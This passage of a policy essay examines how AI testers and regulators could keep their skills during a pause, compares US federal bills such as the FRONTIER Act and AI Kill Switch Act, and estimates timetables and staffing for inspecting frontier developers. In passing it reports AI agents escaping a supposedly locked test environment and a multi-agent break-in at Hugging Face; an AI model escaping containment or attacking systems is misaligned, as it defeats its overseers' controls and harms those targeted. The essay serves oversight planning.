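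Supporters and opponents of new warheads have drawn opposite lessons from this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise, and pointed out that NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about a year after the problems appeared. The management was certainly poor, but NNSA would not have needed to relearn the process if it had kept a few experienced people making small batches. Managers also took the risks they did because they overestimated what the organisation still knew.

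An AI regulator could make the same mistake during a pause. It might publish its test procedures, cut its computing budget because there was nothing new to test, and then find when development resumed that no one still on staff could run the tests properly. Continuing to run the tests on existing models would cost much less than relearning how to run them.

### What testers could do with models that stay the same

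AI testers would have an important advantage over weapons designers because they could keep testing. They would also have enough time to finish studying a model before a better one replaces it, which they have lacked since 2023.

AI tests now go out of date quickly. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Epoch issued a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). By September, about three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the corrected problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to show differences between the best models (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026).

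METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has trouble finding tasks that are hard enough for them. It measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours.

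Suppose METR wrote reliable tasks of up to 64 hours. To check the length of a 64-hour task, a skilled person would have to work on it full-time for more than a week and a half, and METR would want several people to try each task. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found that a closely related measure was doubling a little faster than every four and a half months. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would rise from 16 hours to 64 in eight months. If writing and checking the new tasks took that long, they would be out of date as soon as they were ready. During a pause, models would still be at 16 hours when the work was finished.

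A stable set of models would also help with training. Two recruits could test the same model separately and compare results, and an experienced tester could explain any differences. Repeating a test matters because a single result can come from luck or a faulty question, as the FrontierMath errors suggest.

### What they would not learn

During the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958, weapons designers grew overconfident because they had no tests to prove them wrong. AI testers could face a similar problem without new models. A team may believe that its methods would detect a dangerous ability in the next generation of models, but it can't find out until that generation exists. After two years of testing the same models, the team might mistake its knowledge of their weaknesses for a general understanding of AI.

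During a pause, AI testers could partly make up for the lack of new models by developing a method on models from 2025 and checking whether it predicts how models from 2026 behave. Weapons designers did something similar when they used a new computer program only after it had predicted the results of earlier tests. The testers would have to be people who had not studied the 2026 models, or they would know the answers in advance. A regulator could set some recent models aside for this purpose at the start of a pause. The exercise would still cover only the differences between existing models.

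Testers could also lose touch with how companies train models. Developers would presumably keep thinking about better methods during a pause, and if they kept the results secret, the first new models might work in ways that no official had seen. People who had spent the pause inside a regulator would be further behind than recent recruits from industry. The operators of Japan's idle reactors could at least practise on simulators, because they knew which reactors they would run afterwards.

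If a compute overhang caused a jump in capabilities when development resumed, the new tests might not last long either. METR's imagined 64-hour tasks leave room for two doublings, so they would be too easy from the start if the first model after the pause were three doublings ahead.

### Would existing models still teach testers something new?

Supporters of a pause can reply that testers would keep learning because people would keep using existing models. Testers would indeed learn about many failures this way. Users try things testers never thought of, and criminals look for weaknesses testers missed. Companies could also combine existing models in new ways. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together, and developers could still set up groups that large without training new models.

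A model's abilities can also grow after its training ends, because the software around it improves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best model scored 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with features that OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory.

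So a ban on training would not completely stop the technology from changing, and testers would have new abilities to discover. This supports the reply, but it also weakens part of the case for a pause, because the technology would keep changing while testers worked. It would probably change more slowly than it does now, since developers would run out of easy improvements to the software, but nobody has halted training for long enough to find out.

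Knowledge that comes from building new models is harder to maintain during a pause. Officials can learn how an existing model fails by continuing to use it, but they won't learn which abilities appear with more computing power or what the early signs of trouble in a training run look like. A regulator that had to license training runs would need to know both.

Testers would probably learn more in the first year of a pause than in a normal year, because they have such a large backlog of work on existing models. The benefit would shrink as they cleared that backlog. By the third or fourth year, boredom and departures could become a bigger problem than lack of time.

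### Which skills would last

The Manhattan Project drew on skills people had learned elsewhere. James Tuck, who suggested the explosive lenses that Los Alamos used to squeeze a bomb's core, had worked on armour-piercing charges in Britain. Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on how fluids move, supplied much of the physical intuition that the laboratory's more mathematical physicists lacked. Both men applied what they knew to a device that had never existed. An AI regulator's staff would similarly keep their broader skills when new models arrived, but would have to replace much of their detailed knowledge.

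| Work | Likely to carry over | Likely to need redoing |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | Telling real ability from luck, cheating or a faulty question | Particular benchmarks and their pass marks |
| Drawing out a model's abilities | Trying several approaches before concluding that it can't do something | Particular prompts and supporting software |
| Security | Controlling access and isolating a test from the internet | Defences matched to what current models can break |
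| Investigating incidents | Preserving logs and working out what happened in what order | Knowledge of how a particular model misbehaves |
| Audit | Checking whether a company followed its own procedures | Danger thresholds written into those procedures |

Audit expertise should stay useful longest, because it mostly concerns what people in a company did and recorded. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities will probably go out of date fastest. The two ARC scores show how much these methods matter, since a tester using only the standard software would have badly underestimated the model. Thresholds also go out of date quickly, as the argument over the EU's computing limit suggests.

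Security falls somewhere in between. The principle of isolating a dangerous system is old, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that its engineers believed was locked. A team that spent a pause building a secure test site would still have to assume that the next models might escape.

A regulator that spent a pause writing hundreds of difficult questions for current models might have to discard most of those questions. It would do better to treat writing them partly as practice, and to judge recruits by whether they could design a good test for a model they had never seen. When development resumed, officials could ask that the first new model be only slightly more capable than the old ones, so that they could check their methods before relying on them.

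## A timetable for licensing and inspecting frontier AI

American developers still need no federal permission to train or release a frontier model. The closest thing to official review is an executive order of 2 June 2026, under which developers can let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Agencies had until 1 August to design this voluntary system (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), though some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

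A federal regulator could borrow from state laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the main duties in a draft federal bill of June 2026 largely mirrored these state laws.

The same draft could also have overridden the state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If a federal law cancelled state audits before federal evaluators were ready, the country would have less oversight than before. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, raised this problem in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

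### Four federal proposals

| Proposal | Main power | Main time limits | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department licenses outside evaluators and can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Rules within 180 days; suspensions of 45 or 90 days | In the House, with a revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Rules within 90 days; incident reports within 15 days | In committee |
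| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) reviews models before release | 30 days for each review, with a possible 30 more | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and review developers; a federal judge can halt a model | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Private draft shared with members of Congress |

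The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit, starting a year after the law passed. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework.

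Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the framework was good enough and would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Registration would be compulsory but would not amount to a licence, because a company would only have to file a statement and pay a fee.

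Even if everyone met the deadlines, the first evaluator's report could arrive 29 months after the law passed. The licensing rules are due after six months. If the first licence followed five months later, the largest developers would then have a year to hire an evaluator, and the evaluator would have six months to report.

The bill also does little to build the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the responsible official, an under secretary of commerce. The bill authorises no appropriation or special pay, and only narrow fees. FedScoop reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the existing US AI centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Obernolte introduced a bill without that funding in the same month that he told a House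 hearing the centre needed about that much.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would still make the initial decision to release a dangerous model. The government would have to notice the danger and then justify stopping the release.

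The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets the shortest deadline, giving officials 90 days to write binding rules that require companies to be able to shut down their systems. Voluntary standards on how to do so would not be due for another 90 days, so companies might have to comply before they had any official advice. Officials could inspect a company's sites to check that it had obeyed a shutdown order, but the bill provides no money or inspectors for this.

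The bill may also not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. But the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports, much as drug companies could under the 1938 law. Another bill, the U.S. Senate's S. 2938, would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they met its requirements. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation programme.

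Anthropic's draft would leave officials with less power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Later that month, Amodei proposed letting regulators block releases themselves.

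None of these proposals is close to becoming law. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand, but a week later she had not released the text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. The next Congress would have to start again on any bill that had not passed by then.

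President Trump could also veto any of them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will fall well short of both.

### From a simple halt to a limit on risk

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest starting with rules that are easy to enforce and moving to better ones as the necessary skills develop (*How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project, 2026).

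The easiest rule is a temporary halt to improving models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for training. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could do this now with almost no preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

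Training could then resume under limits on computing power. A company might have to reserve 70 percent of its computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Outside auditors would check these shares. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research, so labeling other work as safety research would risk giving trade secrets to competitors. The auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project really concerned safety. Alternatively, the government could let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier or more.

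Eventually, outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company's work created, and the government would enforce a maximum. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than 1 percent existential risk a month. If each month's risk were independent, a company just below that limit would run a risk of about 11 percent a year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>). If six companies did so independently, the combined risk would be about 52 percent a year. A publicly acceptable limit would have to be far lower, and no assessor can yet measure such small risks reliably.

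Lifland and colleagues still consider this the best system if a government can run it well. They acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, which makes it easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse. A simple halt requires far less judgement, so it could come first while assessors learn the job.

### The objection that law takes years

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing statute clearly gives the government these powers. Congress would have to pass one, then fund and staff an agency. The commenter expected the agency to take 12 to 24 months to publish draft rules, collect and answer comments, and issue a final version, and the whole process to take four to six years before a rule could be enforced. Companies could then sue, and a single judge could suspend the rule. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed bills within days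 in an emergency.

GAO found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a major standard, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Courts review that agency's standards unusually strictly, so an AI regulator might be faster. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department finished emergency drilling rules in a little over five months, but its main rule on well control took six years.

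Congress's speed in an emergency therefore answers only part of the objection. Congress took two months to pass the law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), but replacing the airport screeners took another year.

Ordering a halt can be much quicker than building a regulator. The Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling within six weeks of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, without a new law, because companies already needed its permits. A judge still blocked the order about three weeks later. Lifland and colleagues are probably right that an AI halt would be technically simple, but too optimistic about the law, because AI developers need no such permits.

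### From the decision to the first inspection

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's published plan for federal rules because it reads as a list of obligations when it is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Any timetable has to put these prerequisites in order.

The fast and slow times below come mostly from the bills and from other regulators' experience, because nobody has yet licensed evaluators of frontier AI under such a law.

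| Step | Can start | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a statute | At once | 2 months: TSA | 39 months: the EU's AI Act |
| Provide money | After the statute | 1 month: the consumer bureau's first request for funds | 14 months: extra posts at the EU AI Office, from proposal to the 2027 budget |
| Appoint a head | After the statute | 3 months: deadline in a draft bill for the US AI centre | 18 months: the consumer bureau |
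| Hire and train inspectors | Once there is money | 6 months: average hiring time for a drilling inspector, with no training | 30 months: the same, plus two years of training as in Japan |
| Write the rules | Once there is a head | 10 months: Japan's nuclear standards | 24 months: the top of the blog reader's range |
| Defend them in court | Once the rules are final | No delay | 12 months: the order against Japan's Takahama reactors |
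| License outside evaluators | Once the rules are secure | 5 months: first deepwater permit under the 2010 rules | 14 months: first reactor approval under Japan's new standards |
| Get access to developers | Once evaluators have licences | 1 month: the EU's first information requests | 12 months: time the FRONTIER Act allows for hiring an evaluator |
| Complete the first inspection | Once evaluators have access | 1 month: a review under the American AI Security Act | 6 months: the longest gap between reports under the FRONTIER Act |

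The longest chain of steps starts with the statute, continues through the appointment of a head, the rules, any court case, and the evaluators' licences and access, and ends with the inspection. It takes 22 months at the fast speeds and 125 months (more than ten years) at the slow ones, though a country would have to be unlucky at every step to take that long. The blog reader's figure of four to six years for an enforceable rule falls well inside this range.

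Hiring faster would not bring the first inspection forward, because at either speed the first inspectors are ready before the rules. At the fast speed, they are ready seven months after the law passes, six months before the rules. At the slow speed, they are ready after 44 months, and the rules are upheld in court after 54. However, an agency with few inspectors could carry out few inspections, and it would need some good engineers early to help write the rules.

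If government inspectors did the evaluations themselves, the agency could skip licensing outside evaluators. This would shorten the fast timetable from 22 months to 17, but the government would need more technical staff.

### Inspectors for six developers

Suppose six companies each release four important models a year, and a team of eight testers spends a month on each model. The 24 reviews would keep two teams busy all year if the releases were evenly spaced. Companies often release models close together, so three teams would be safer. The other figures below are also assumptions. The figure of two resident inspectors at each company is based on American practice at nuclear plants.

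| Work | Assumption | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | Three teams of eight | 24 |
| Watching development from inside | Two residents at each company | 12 |
| Checking security and records | Two people for each company | 12 |
| Investigating incidents | One team | 8 |
| Cover for training, leave and vacancies | About 15 percent of the above | 8 |
| Total | | 64 |

The total depends heavily on the number of models. If companies released twice as many and the agency doubled its testing teams, it would need about 92 technical staff.

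With one lawyer, manager or administrator for every two technical staff, the basic agency would have 96 people. IFP's estimates for the US AI centre come to about $450,000 per employee, including contractors and computing, so the agency would cost around $43 million a year. This is more than four times the centre's current appropriation, but less than half of what the June draft would have authorised.

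Even with enough money, the agency could not hire 64 inspectors at once. Britain's AI Security Institute has added about three technical staff a month, and at that pace hiring all 64 would take 21 months. If the first arrived seven months after the law passed, the agency would have about 39 by the first inspection in month 20, which might be enough for three or four companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission added about seven staff a month after the financial crisis, and at that rate hiring would take about nine months.

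### The supply of outside evaluators

If outside evaluators took over the model testing, the government would need about 37 technical staff instead of 64, though it would need some people to supervise the evaluators. But the evaluators would have to find most of the missing testers, probably from the same small group of specialists.

The FRONTIER Act would further narrow the choice of evaluators by requiring them to prove their independence from the AI industry. It would let them subcontract specialised work, but subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The under secretary would also have to revoke an evaluator's licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. AI tests go out of date within months, so this could happen often. A pause would let evaluators use their methods for longer and give new evaluators time to qualify.

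The federal government could use research centres it already funds to assess frontier AI. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department designate some of them as outside assessors. It names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, all of which have worked on AI and computer security. This would probably be quicker than waiting for new companies to form, though the centres would also have to compete for people who know how frontier models work.

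Evaluators also need access that a company can't withdraw. Another reader on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR's close access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it if an audit threatened to constrain training. The law gives bank examiners access, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for evaluators at the largest developers.

### Pauses of 6, 24 and 60 months

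The table assumes that a pause begins on the day the regulator's founding law passes, which makes good use of the time.

| Length of pause | Ready at the fast speed | Ready at the slow speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A budget and a head; rules three months into drafting; first recruits about to arrive | The law, without a budget or a head |
| 24 months | First inspection complete for four months | A budget and a head; rules six months into drafting; first recruits in training |
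| 60 months | More than three years of inspections | Rules in force and some trained inspectors; evaluators still waiting for licences |

A six-month pause ends before the first inspection, whether the government moves quickly or slowly. Speed matters most in a 24-month pause, which can end with a working inspection system if the government is fast or half-written rules if it is slow. After 60 months, even a slow government could send its own inspectors into companies, but outside evaluators would need more than another year to be ready.

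If companies or a president started the pause before Congress had acted, some or all of the pause would pass while Congress worked on the law. That work would take two months at the fast speed and 39 months at the slow speed, which is longer than even a three-year pause.

### What to prepare before a pause

Many of these steps could happen before the pause. Wiblin expects another shocking incident to make politicians much more willing to act, and wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. Drafting can be quick. Obernolte and Trahan reworked the June draft into the FRONTIER Act over seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases.

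Officials could also draft the rules early and choose an acting head. The consumer bureau's planners started two months before its law passed. If an acting head took over on the first day and the rules took five months, as the emergency drilling rules did, the first inspection would come about 12 months after the law instead of 20. If evaluators could also apply while the rules were in draft and receive licences as soon as the rules were final, the first inspection would come after about seven months.

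Congress could fund the AI centre through a bill it has to pass anyway, as Wiblin suggests, so that the centre could hire and train people before it had any new powers. It could also agree on standard terms for secure access with the companies that already share models voluntarily.

An international pause would need further preparation, because each government would want to check that the others were complying. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical tools. Governments could start this work without agreeing to pause.

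If the government finished all the domestic preparation beforehand, a six-month pause would, in the best case, end only about a month before the first inspection. But the government would then have done most of the work before the pause began.
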